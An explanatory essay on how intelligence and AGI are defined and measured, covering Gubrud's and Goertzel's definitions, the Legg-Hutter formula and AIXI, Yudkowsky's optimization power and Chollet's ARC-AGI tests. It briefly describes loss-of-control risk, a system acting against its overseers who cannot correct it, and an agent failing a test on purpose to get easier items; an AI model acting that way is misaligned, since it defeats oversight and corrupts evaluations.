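# Definitions of intelligence and AGI, and their use in classifying AI capabilities for risk

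## What the words mean and what a definition is for

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a name for AI with broad abilities at roughly human level. Several companies say they aim to build it, and researchers, officials and investors argue about when it will arrive and how dangerous it will be, but they do not agree on what would count as AGI. Psychologists and computer scientists have no agreed definition of "intelligence" either.

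The disagreement is clearest when well-informed people judge the same system. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of an "AGI era" after the company released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales's AI institute, was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do that Astra cannot, as Information Age reported in *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*. The AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither Brockman nor Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had also declared that AGI had arrived, had named a definition or a test.

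An older disagreement is about large language models, the software behind chatbots, which learns by predicting the next word of a text. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), that AGI arrived with the first of these models, because the list of things one could ask of them was open-ended. Joscha Bach, who has worked on AGI since the field's early days, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet and would learn far more from far less text. The two could agree on every fact about a model and still classify it differently, because Agüera y Arcas looks at the range of things it can be asked to do, while Bach looks at how efficiently it learns.

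Some of the disagreement is about facts, though. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, found that even with a shared definition, colleagues with similar training and evidence often disagree widely about when AGI will come and how dangerous it will be. *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an essay on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, argues that the disagreement itself proves AGI is not here, since a real arrival would end the argument. That doesn't follow, because people with incompatible definitions can keep disagreeing whatever the machine does.

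### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), in which Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland warned that self-replicating molecular factories, or military production run entirely by AI, could set off an arms race too fast to control. Gubrud used the term for systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and could serve in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. They did not have to be conscious or built like a brain, as long as they could replace people in tasks such as running a mine, flying a plane or planning a battle. Gubrud doubted that real systems would settle at the human level, and thought they would take unexpected forms and bypass it.

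*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, quotes this definition without the words "industrial or military", which makes it milder than Gubrud's original.

Hardly anyone noticed the 1997 paper, and the current use of the term comes from a second, independent coinage. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to powerful, broadly capable AI. Its working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he recalls emailing friends for a better title. Shane Legg, a former employee, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel dates this to around 2002, while Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, say 2001. "Strong AI" was an existing term, but it implied that all other AI, even the chess computer Deep Blue, was weak, which seemed unfair. Philosophers also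 already used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds.

Goertzel and Pennachin (2007), in *Artificial general intelligence*, said they were naming a body of work that did not yet have a name. Their definition differs from Gubrud's, so the term had two meanings almost from the start. As Burnell and colleagues quote it, an AGI has a reasonable degree of self-understanding and "autonomous self-control", and can solve varied complex problems and learn to solve problems that are new to it. A machine that could run a factory on command but had no understanding of itself might meet Gubrud's definition but would not meet theirs.

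Goertzel was not especially fond of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" at first. He came to like it well enough, though he notes that no real system will be totally general and that nobody has a totally clear idea what "intelligence" means outside abstract mathematics. The phrase spread anyway, and Legg went on to co-found DeepMind. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable ...", and OpenAI has elsewhere described it as AI that is "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, questioned the second wording in Information Age, asking which humans, smarter at what, and with which tools.

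Policy writers are no more consistent. The Millennium Project, in a submission to the United Nations, sorts AI into narrow, general and super, and describes general AI as having goals "set by humans". *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the US Marine Corps University, treats AGI as another word for superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people in all relevant domains. Sarma and colleagues list eight senses of AGI in current use. In one of them, an AGI formulates complex goals of its own, which is nearly the opposite of the Millennium Project's description.

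### Seventy definitions of intelligence

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists some seventy definitions: eighteen from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, thirty-five from psychologists and eighteen from AI researchers. Alfred Binet, a pioneer of intelligence testing, considered judgement or good sense central to intelligence. Two AI researchers, Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank, defined it respectively as the ability to solve hard problems and as "getting better over time". A program that solves hard problems but never improves would meet Minsky's definition but not Schank's.

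Legg and Hutter think the definitions differ less than they appear to. They find three recurring features in the list: intelligence belongs to an agent interacting with an environment, it relates to success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They combine these into a single definition based on achieving goals across many environments. They had already built a similar formal theory, so they were not neutral readers. Some entries also fit the summary only loosely (one psychologist's definition is just "cognitive ability"). Legg and Hutter concede that it is hard to call any definition objectively correct, but claim that some are more concise, precise and general than others.

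### Describing what a system can do

A few plainer words make it possible to describe a system without first deciding whether it is intelligent.

*Performance* is how well a system does a given task, usually compared with people. *Generality* is how wide a range of tasks it can do at a given standard. A pocket calculator beats any human at long division but can do almost nothing else, so its performance is superhuman and its generality tiny. An early chatbot would attempt a poem, a recipe or a legal question and do all of them badly. Musser uses much the same pair of examples to show that level and breadth are separate dimensions. People often conflate the two in everyday talk, and Agüera y Arcas complains that many now say AGI when they mean superintelligence. The separation isn't perfect, because counting the tasks a system can do requires deciding how well it must do them. The early chatbot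 was very general if it only had to produce a relevant answer, but it loses most of that range if the answer must be worth paying for.

*Autonomy* is how far a system acts without human direction. A satellite navigator and a driverless taxi may plan the same route equally well, but the taxi is more autonomous because it follows the route without a human driver.

A *capability* is what a system can do when it tries and has suitable tools, and a *propensity* is what it tends to do. Most drivers can run a red light but seldom do. One success shows that a system has a capability, but a failure may only mean that it did not try or lacked a tool. Identifying a propensity requires observing the system on many occasions, preferably ordinary ones. Burnell and colleagues count willingness to take risks and alignment with human values among the propensities. Their framework does not give a full account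 of propensities, though they call the subject critical for decisions about deployment.

The last distinction is between a *model*, the trained network itself, and its *harness*, the software around it (memory, tools, instructions) that lets it carry out a task. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, since developers often don't disclose its inner workings and the parts may be hard to separate. They acknowledge the awkward result that the intelligence attributed to a model then depends on its harness, as if a person became cleverer when handed a calculator. The harness can change a score greatly, so a score is hard to interpret unless the harness is named. The AGI Society reports that one 2026 model scored 62.7% on a reasoning test in a standard harness and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests.

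### Definitions that name a test

In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote that intelligence is "what is measured by intelligence tests". This is an *operational definition*, which defines a term by the test or measurement that determines whether it applies. It is attractive because two people who accept it can settle a disagreement about whether a system is intelligent by running the test.

The drawback of Boring's sentence is that nobody who accepts it can object that the test measures the wrong thing. That objection is about *construct validity*, meaning whether a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. A spelling test has little construct validity if the pupils saw the word list the night before. Burnell and colleagues describe a similar problem in AI, where questions about historical events are meant to test a system's memory but measure its searching if it can use the internet.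 Leaked test questions and tasks that mix several abilities also reduce construct validity. Walsh makes this kind of objection to treating any one benchmark as the test for AGI. He thinks the "general" in the name probably means that there will never be a single test.

Whether an operational definition is worth its cost depends on what people want it for.

### Three jobs for a definition

People put definitions of AGI to three different jobs: to measure progress, to trigger a consequence, and to carry an argument.

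A definition used to measure progress should allow for degrees. Burnell and colleagues propose testing systems on ten mental faculties and comparing each result with the range of scores from a broad sample of adults. This produces a profile of each system's strengths and weaknesses. They expect to revise the list of faculties as AI changes, which is only a small drawback for researchers.

The same features would be a nuisance in a contract, where the parties need a single line, fixed in advance, that people with opposed interests can check. OpenAI and Microsoft used AGI as such a line for years. Willison (2026), a programmer who collected the successive wordings on his weblog, quotes a version under which an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel did so or through 2030,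 whichever came first. In February 2026 the companies said the definition and the process were unchanged. In April they dropped the clause, as The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* recounts, and Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence that runs through 2032. A date is a poor description of machine intelligence, but it is an excellent contract term because it doesn't need a panel to verify it. According to Huxiu, Brockman now calls AGI more of a mission-level idea.

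Governments deciding what should trigger safeguards face a similar choice. One option is the amount of computation used to train a model. Sarma and colleagues see why this appeals to officials, who may find computation easier to observe than capability. But they call the measure crude, because the same amount of computation does not always produce the same capability and a developer can design a model to stay just under the threshold.

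A trigger must also specify which event counts as arrival. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three events: a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; it spreads into widely used products; and it has measurable effects on society. Productivity gains across American manufacturing took two to four decades to appear after factories began to electrify, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. A forecaster who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. Wording alone can also change an estimate by decades. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

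A definition used in an argument has to pick out the property the argument depends on. Gubrud's does this well. Gubrud argues that people limited the pace of past arms races, because they tire, make mistakes and resist orders, and that machines able to replace them in factories and armies would remove that limit. The definition accordingly specifies the ability to substitute for human labour. If it had required consciousness, it would have excluded machines that lack consciousness but would be just as dangerous in an arms race.

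Different arguments about the risks of AI depend on different properties of AI systems. One kind of risk is misuse, in which a person uses a system to do harm, such as breaking into computer networks. Another is loss of human control, in which a system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop or correct it. A third is social and economic disruption, which can happen even when every system does what its owner wants, for example if paid work disappears faster than people can adjust.

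Misuse may require high performance in only one field. Loss of control depends most on autonomy and propensity. Disruption depends heavily on generality, but also on price and how fast firms adopt the technology, which are not properties of intelligence. A definition that is useful in a debate about jobs can therefore mislead in a debate about control. Sarma and colleagues note that a system might count as AGI on economic grounds but lack the independent pursuit of goals that worries safety researchers. They add that dangerous abilities in hacking or biology may come before AGI under any definition. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have accordingly tied their extra safeguards to specific dangerous capabilities, so a model can trigger them without anyone deciding whether it is generally intelligent.

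## Intelligence as success at goals across many environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, condensed the definitions they had collected into the statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ...". They then turned it into a formula that gives any agent a score, whether a person, a dog or a chess computer.

*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), a review of such definitions, places the one-sentence definition among those closest to a consensus, for non-human agents as well as people. The formula is more contested because it must specify which environments count and how much weight each one gets, which the sentence leaves open.

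### The formula

The setting comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. In each turn, an agent acts, and its environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. Nobody has to explain the task to the agent, because the goal is defined by what brings reward.

In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins, the agent guesses how many heads will come up, and a right guess earns a dollar. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head, which wins half the time. If the coins are heavily biased, an agent that keeps track of the results will notice and change its guess.

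The score of an agent is a weighted sum of its results in all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π (pi) is the agent. Mathematically it is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, whatever has happened so far. How the agent arrives at its actions makes no difference.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a similar rule for the next observation and reward.
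- E is the set of all environments whose rules a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to earn in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the resulting score, which Legg and Hutter call universal intelligence.

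Legg and Hutter cap total reward because an agent that lives forever could otherwise collect an infinite amount, and infinite totals can't be used to compare agents. The usual solution is to discount later rewards at a fixed rate, but any fixed rate sets a planning horizon. With a discount factor of 0.95 per step, for example, an agent looks only about 20 steps ahead. Legg and Hutter wanted a single definition that didn't require the user to choose a horizon.

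K is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. It is small for a string of a trillion zeros, because a short program can print "0" in a loop. A long string of coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. K also depends on the machine that runs the program, so Legg and Hutter fix a *reference machine*, a universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program).

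Each extra bit of K halves an environment's weight, so the simplest environments count most. The weights must be unequal because E is infinite, and infinitely many equal weights cannot add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to build in Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. They illustrate the principle with a question from an intelligence test: what follows 2, 4, 6, 8? Nearly everyone answers 10. But the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6, 8 for k = 1 to 4, and it gives 58 next. The testers mark 10 as correct because the rule behind it is simpler.

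Complexity in this sense is different from difficulty. An intricate environment that gives full reward whatever the agent does has a high K but is easy.

Legg and Hutter considered how a few agents would score under the formula. An agent that acts at random scores low. Deep Blue also scores low, because it gets a lot of reward in one fairly complex environment, chess, and little elsewhere. A crude learning program scores higher than Deep Blue. It keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation, and takes that action 90% of the time. This order is right if the formula is meant to measure generality. Legg and Hutter thought humans might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses. A high Υ may therefore be quite different from "roughly human-level ability", which is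 how AGI is usually described.

### A worked example

To illustrate the effect of the weights, suppose there are only three environments and two agents, A and B, and that two reference machines assign different program lengths to the environments.

| Environment | A's expected reward | B's expected reward | K and weight, first machine | K and weight, second machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2 (1/4) | 6 (1/64) |
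| 2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 4 (1/16) | 4 (1/16) |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 6 (1/64) | 2 (1/4) |

On the first machine, A scores 0.9/4 + 0.2/16 + 0.2/64, or about 0.241. B scores 0.5/4 + 0.9/16 + 0.9/64, or about 0.195. A ranks as more intelligent, even though B does far better in two of the three environments, because the first environment carries sixteen times the weight of the third.

The order flips on the second machine, where A scores about 0.077 and B about 0.289. The agents and environments are the same, and only the programming language has changed.

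Changing the reference machine can raise K by at most the length of a translating program, because any universal machine can imitate any other if given such a program. Legg and Hutter point out that this length is small for reasonable machines. But K is in an exponent, so a shift of four bits, which is enough for the example, multiplies or divides a weight by sixteen. They acknowledge that the relative intelligence of two agents can change with the machine, but expect the effect to be minor for very capable agents as long as the reference machine is simple.

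### AIXI, and how far the score depends on the machine

Hutter had already described AIXI, the agent that gets the highest possible score. AIXI starts with the weights 2^(−K), adjusts them at each step according to how well each environment accounts for events so far, considers all possible futures, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it, because it needs the exact value of K, which can't be computed, and even if K were known the calculation would take far too long. It serves as an ideal to compare real systems with. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses it this way, treating AGI and superintelligence as regions on a single continuum of Legg-Hutter scores with AIXI at the far end. On this view, neither needs an exact threshold.

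AIXI is the most intelligent agent only if the scorer uses the same reference machine as AIXI does. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, worked out how badly things can go otherwise. They describe the choice of machine as a choice of *universal mixture*, a weighted blend of environments in which every environment has a weight above zero. Their scores use discounted rewards and lie between 0 and 1. They proved three results, in which ε stands for any positive number, however small:

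- Take any mixture as the scoring standard. Some AIXI, built on a different universal mixture, scores less than ε above the lowest score that any agent can get.
- Take any AIXI. Under some universal mixture it scores at most ε, while the best possible score is at least 1 − ε.
- Take any computable policy, meaning any rule of action that a program could follow. Under some universal mixture its score is within ε of the maximum.

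The third result is that, with the right choice of machine, an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the most intelligent agent. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

The proof of the second result uses an environment designed so that AIXI's first action leads to "hell", with reward 0 forever, and every other first action leads to "heaven", with reward 1 forever. A new mixture gives this environment a weight of 0.999 and shares the remaining 0.001 among all environments in their old proportions. Each environment still has a positive weight, so the new mixture is as universal as the old one. Under the new mixture, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. The flip in the toy example works the same way, by only moving weight towards the environments where B does well.

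For the other two results, Leike and Hutter use a *dogmatic prior*. It gives great weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a prescribed policy, but gives no further reward once the agent deviates. An AIXI with this prior never deviates, so it never learns that it wouldn't be punished. If the policy predicts only every third bit of a string correctly, AIXI will still follow it and do worse than random guessing.

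These results are about the worst case. They prove that bad machines exist, and Leike and Hutter call the ones in their proofs unnatural. All the machines a sensible person would choose may well rank agents in much the same way, as Legg and Hutter expected.

Nobody has managed to define "natural". Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, and found that the calculation has no stable solution. Another idea is to require short translating programs between the chosen machine and a standard one, but then someone has to choose the standard. Bad machines are also not far from ordinary ones by that measure. For example, a machine that makes AIXI abandon a dogma only when it expects a reward below 0.001 can simulate an ordinary machine with at most about ten extra bits.

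The score's dependence on the reference machine is a limited problem for *From AGI to ASI*, which uses the score as inspiration for coarse categories and calculates nothing from it. But each reference machine has its own continuum, and an agent near the top of one may be near the bottom of another.

### From a definition to a test

No program can compute K. Finding the shortest program that produces a given output would require running all the shorter candidates to see what they print. Some of them never stop, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can identify in advance which ones. A search can lower the estimate of K by finding a shorter program, but it cannot in general prove that no shorter one exists.

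Legg and Hutter did not regard this as a fault in a definition, and compared it with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any regularity, then check real sequences with a finite set of tests. If they defined randomness as passing those tests, someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed. Boring's definition of intelligence as what the tests measure has the same weakness. Legg and Hutter preferred to state the ideal first and look for better tests later.

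*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), by Legg and Joel Veness, takes a first look at whether the formula could grade working programs. José Hernández-Orallo and Dowe went further in *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010) and redesigned the measure for use as a test. Hernández-Orallo had earlier devised the C-test, a set of letter series of known complexity (a, d, g, j is an easy one). People's results on it correlated closely with their IQ scores. Other researchers then wrote a specialised program that did reasonably well on some ordinary IQ tests, which suggested that series puzzles were too narrow to test machines. This led to interest in environments where the examinee has to act.

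One way to turn the Legg-Hutter definition into a test is to sample environments by their weights and cut each trial short. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe estimate that the sixteen or so environments with complexity K of 4 or less would then carry about 95% of the weight. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) similarly objects that environments with K up to 100 almost completely determine the score, though nearly all environments are more complex. One proposal is to exclude environments below some minimum complexity, but there is no clear way to choose the minimum, and the remaining environments would all be too hard for weak agents.

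Hernández-Orallo and Dowe changed several parts of the measure. They replaced K with Ktmax, the length of a program plus the logarithm of its longest response time within a set number of turns. Programs that take too long to respond now count as complex, and the limit on turns makes Ktmax computable. They kept only *reward-sensitive* environments, where the agent's actions can always affect its reward. This rules out the heaven and hell of Leike and Hutter's proof, although an environment could still qualify if, after a wrong first move, it gave almost no reward but let the agent's actions change the amount slightly. Finally, they let rewards run from −1 to 1 and required environments to be *balanced*, so that an agent acting at random has an expected reward of 0.

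The test itself adapts to the examinee:

1. Start at complexity level 1, with a time slot of one microsecond.
2. Pick an unused environment at the current level, let the agent act in it until the slot ends, and record its average reward.
3. Change the level in proportion to the reward. An average of 0.4 at level 10 moves the agent up to level 12, and −0.4 moves it down to 8.
4. Lengthen the time slot by half and repeat.
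5. Whenever someone stops the test, report the mean of all the recorded rewards.

The tiny first time slot lets the same procedure test a fast program and a slow animal. After 35 rounds, which take about three seconds in total, the slot is longer than a second and a person can begin to respond. The zeros from the earlier rounds stay in the average, so speed counts, but they matter less the longer the test lasts. An agent that fails on purpose to get easier environments has to take negative rewards. An agent could also guess wildly, get lucky and then stop acting, so the averaging rule drops more and more of the latest rewards while the agent is inactive.

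The resulting measure has a similar aim to the 2007 formula but gives complex environments more weight, and two agents may face quite different sets of environments. It is also unclear what the final score shows, because the level rises as an agent succeeds, until the agent begins to struggle. An agent that stalls at level 5 could therefore end up with a similar average to one that stalls at level 50. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had not yet confirmed that the average stays above zero if the test runs indefinitely, or determined how long a human or an ape would need for a reliable score.

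### Optimization power and Goertzel's narrower measures

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed measuring how highly the outcome a system brings about ranks among all possible outcomes, judged by the system's own preferences. Optimization power, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of one over the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. It is one bit if half of the outcomes are at least as good, and ten bits if only one in 1,024 is.

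This measure needs a baseline rather than a reference machine. The baseline is a way of counting or weighting the possible outcomes as they would be if nobody were steering. The number of bits depends on the baseline, much as Υ depends on the reference machine. The measure also needs the system's preferences, which are easy to invent after the fact. Any particular run of thirty coin tosses has about a one-in-a-billion chance, so if we say afterward that a mind wanted exactly that run, we must credit it with thirty bits. Yudkowsky therefore credits something with a preference only if doing so improves predictions by more than the penalty for the added assumption.

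Readers of the essay raised objections that apply to outcome measures in general. One noted that wealth and power also let people reach unlikely goals. Another compared a climber who finds the top of a single hill with one who finds the highest of many peaks. If the two landscapes are the same size, the measure may give both climbers the same number of bits, though the second search seems much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the measure was not meant to measure effort, because how hard a search is depends on who is searching.

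Yudkowsky distinguished optimization power from intelligence, which the essay describes as "efficient cross-domain optimization". MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) later used the phrase for general intelligence. According to a summary of the follow-up essay, intelligence is optimization power divided by the resources used, or by the amount of optimization that went into building the system. In *How to measure optimisation power*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant argued that the division is unnecessary because the measure already accounts for resource use, since a system that runs out of memory achieves nothing and scores zero. This argument works for systems that fail, but without the division, two systems that reach the same result get the same score even if one uses a thousand times the computing power.

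Goertzel's measures stay closer to Legg and Hutter's. *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2009) defines intelligence relative to an assumed measure of how simple goals and environments are. The aim was a definition neither too mathematical to apply to real systems nor too human-centred to apply to anything but people. *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2010) developed this into *pragmatic general intelligence*, an agent's capability to achieve goals in environments, given a stated probability distribution over each. A second version, *efficient* pragmatic general intelligence, adjusts for the computing resources used. Goertzel also proposed a separate measure of how general a system is.

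In the toy example, someone who expects mostly environments 2 and 3 would state that assumption and conclude that B is more intelligent. If B needed ten times as much computing as A, and we adjusted for this by simple division, B's score would fall from 0.289 to about 0.029, and A would again rank higher, with 0.077. Both answers are legitimate because their assumptions are stated. Goertzel gives up on a single score for all purposes, which seems a small loss given Leike and Hutter's results.

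### Objections to the formula

Some critics, including Bruce Edmonds, argued that the "no free lunch" theorems associated with David Wolpert make universal intelligence impossible. According to these theorems, no search method beats any other when performance is averaged over all possible problems with equal weight. For example, if all sequences of coin tosses are equally likely, a run of a hundred heads doesn't help predict the next toss. A careful statistician then does no better on average than someone who always calls tails, because each sequence that favours the statistician has a counterpart that favours the other.

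Legg and Hutter correctly reply that the theorems do not apply to their definition, because it weights environments unequally. They allow that a broader theorem might limit computable agents, but say they know of none. Their reply also shows how much the definition depends on the weights. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal across all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. For any agent, one can build an environment that rewards exactly what it does and punishes a rival that acts differently. By this standard, which ignores the weights, even a policy of doing nothing is not strictly worse than AIXI.

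Another objection is that the formula ignores how much computation an agent uses. An agent can score well by brute force, or by using a huge table of ready-made answers like the one the philosopher Ned Block imagined passing a conversation test. Leike and Hutter show mathematically that a program can get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by memorising AIXI's responses for enough opening steps. Legg and Hutter accept this consequence and say they "simply do not care" whether an agent is efficient. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argue, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain is smaller. They add that if limits on computing are a fact of nature, the definition need not mention them.

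The rat example is a good argument against dividing every score by brain size. It is weaker as an argument for leaving time out altogether. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe point out that without time, building an intelligent system looks easier than it is, since exhaustive search becomes an acceptable method. A system that finds the right move after a thousand years has not achieved much in a world where the opponent moves tomorrow. The formula does take account of how quickly an agent learns from experience, because rewards missed early on may not come back. (François Chollet's criticism is related: a score for skill alone can reflect large amounts of training or built-in knowledge.)

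The hardest objection to answer is that the weighting hides a value judgement. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter defend that appeal with a story. A man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks a player about each in turn, "Yes or no?" Each "yes" wins the note, except in the thirteenth round, when, unknown to the player, "yes" gets the player shot. Someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say "no" and live, but Legg and Hutter argue that "yes" was still the intelligent answer. A measure of intelligence should therefore favour agents who make the reasonable bet, even though it sometimes loses.

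This is a fair reason to bet on simple patterns when one knows nothing else, but it does not show that simple environments matter more. A hospital ward or a courtroom would take an enormous program to describe, so competence there adds almost nothing to Υ, far less than competence at guessing coin tosses. Someone who weighted environments by their importance to people would rank agents differently without making a mistake. Legg and Hutter list "objective" among the merits of their measure, and the arithmetic is objective once the weights are fixed, but choosing the weights means deciding which kinds of success to count.

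The reward signal involves a similar choice. Leike and Hutter note that the lowest possible score belongs to AIXI's "twin sister", an agent that uses the same calculations to minimize reward. It is just as hard to build as AIXI and would become AIXI if someone reversed the sign of its goal. Υ therefore depends on an agent's goal as well as its ability, and a very able system with no interest in the reward would score low. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) loosens the connection between ability and reward by replacing AIXI's sum of rewards with any continuous utility function, which allows a much wider class of goals. Once the theory treats ability and goal separately, one can ask how freely they combine. The orthogonality thesis is that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal.

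## Intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills

A Legg-Hutter score depends on how much reward an agent earns, so an agent that works out a game in its first few moves scores almost the same as one whose designers built in the winning moves. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, thought the difference between these agents was the main thing to measure. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at unfamiliar tasks.

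### How developers can buy skill

People who play chess well had to learn it, and the same ability would have let them learn many other things. We can therefore reasonably infer that a good human player is intelligent. The inference fails for Deep Blue because its engineers did the learning. In the 1970s, many researchers expected that a chess champion would need planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning, as people do. Deep Blue won by search, and its makers learned how to build a chess computer but little about human thought.

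According to Chollet, developers can "buy" skill in two ways, by building in knowledge or by adding training data. For example, a program could store every situation it has seen, find the stored one most like the present, and copy the action that worked. With enough records it could master any video game, since a game can generate endless data, but it would be nearly helpless in situations unlike those it had stored. OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players. But it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found reliable ways to beat it.

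Chollet concludes that skill at a single task does not demonstrate intelligence unless the task is itself to learn a broad range of new tasks. When a machine gains such a skill, Chollet attributes the intelligence to the researchers who built it. This is his answer to the common complaint that critics stop calling an ability intelligent as soon as a machine has it.

### The formula

Leaving out the symbols, Chollet's formula is:

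Intelligence = the average, over all tasks in the scope, of value × skill × expected [generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

- The *scope* is the set of tasks on which someone wants to compare systems, and each task's *value* is how much success at it matters to them.
- *Skill* is the level of performance the system reaches, usually a threshold that counts as solving the task.
- *Generalisation difficulty* is the share of a good solution that the system still has to supply, given its starting knowledge and the shortest program that would have done perfectly in practice. It is 0 if that program also works in the real test.
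- *Priors* are the share of the solution that the system contains before it starts practising.
- *Experience* is the relevant information the system receives in practice, counted only while it is still new to the system.

The expected value averages over all the ways practice might go. Practice that doesn't lead to the required skill adds nothing, so an unreliable learner scores lower.

A small example from Chollet shows where generalisation difficulty comes from. A program practises on two points on a line, −0.75 (labelled false) and 0.15 (labelled true). The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero". The test point is −0.1, its label is true, and the rule fails. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. Legg and Hutter rewarded agents for betting on the simplest pattern, whereas Chollet warns that the shortest summary of the past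 may leave out something the future needs. (One could equally pick a test point where the simple rule wins, so the example doesn't refute Occam's razor.)

Two learners might start with the same knowledge and end up equally good at a task, though one needs ten lessons and the other a hundred. Even if the fast learner sits through all hundred, Chollet counts only the first ten as experience, because the rest contain nothing new to it. As an invented example, both learners have a generalisation difficulty of 0.6 and priors of 0.2, while experience is 0.4 for the fast learner and 1.0 for the slow one. Dividing generalisation difficulty by the sum of priors and experience gives the fast learner 0.6/0.6, or 1, and the slow one 0.6/1.2, or 0.5. A third system does the task equally well but starts with nine-tenths of the solution built in. Its generalisation difficulty can be at most 0.1, so it can't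 score above 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11.

The scope and values serve the same purpose as Legg and Hutter's weights on environments, but Chollet acknowledges that they are subjective. Chollet rejects a universal scale because human intelligence is specialised. For example, people are good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest. Chollet therefore wants to compare machines with people on tasks that matter to people, and presents the definition as a useful one among many.

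*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but questions whether that is all people ordinarily mean by the word. An old judge who is slow to learn anything new may still give excellent judgements, and most people would call that intelligence. Psychologists call it *crystallised* intelligence and distinguish it from *fluid* intelligence, the ability to cope with novelty, which is the only kind Chollet's definition counts.

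### The ARC-AGI tests

Like Legg and Hutter's formula, this one depends on program lengths that cannot be computed, so nobody can calculate it for a real system. Chollet offered a test instead, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task has about three pairs of coloured grids, and in every pair the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern, or to move a red shape until it touches a blue one. The solver then gets a new first grid and has three tries to draw the second exactly, including its size.

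The tasks assume only knowledge about objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry, which Chollet takes to be roughly inborn in people. Every task has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help, and the handful of examples limits how much experience the solver gets. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%.

The program that won the first public competition, in 2020, searched by brute force through combinations of hand-written operations and solved about 20% of the tasks. In 2024 the best entry reached 53.5% by briefly retraining a neural network during the test. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, which work through a problem at length before answering, then made rapid progress.

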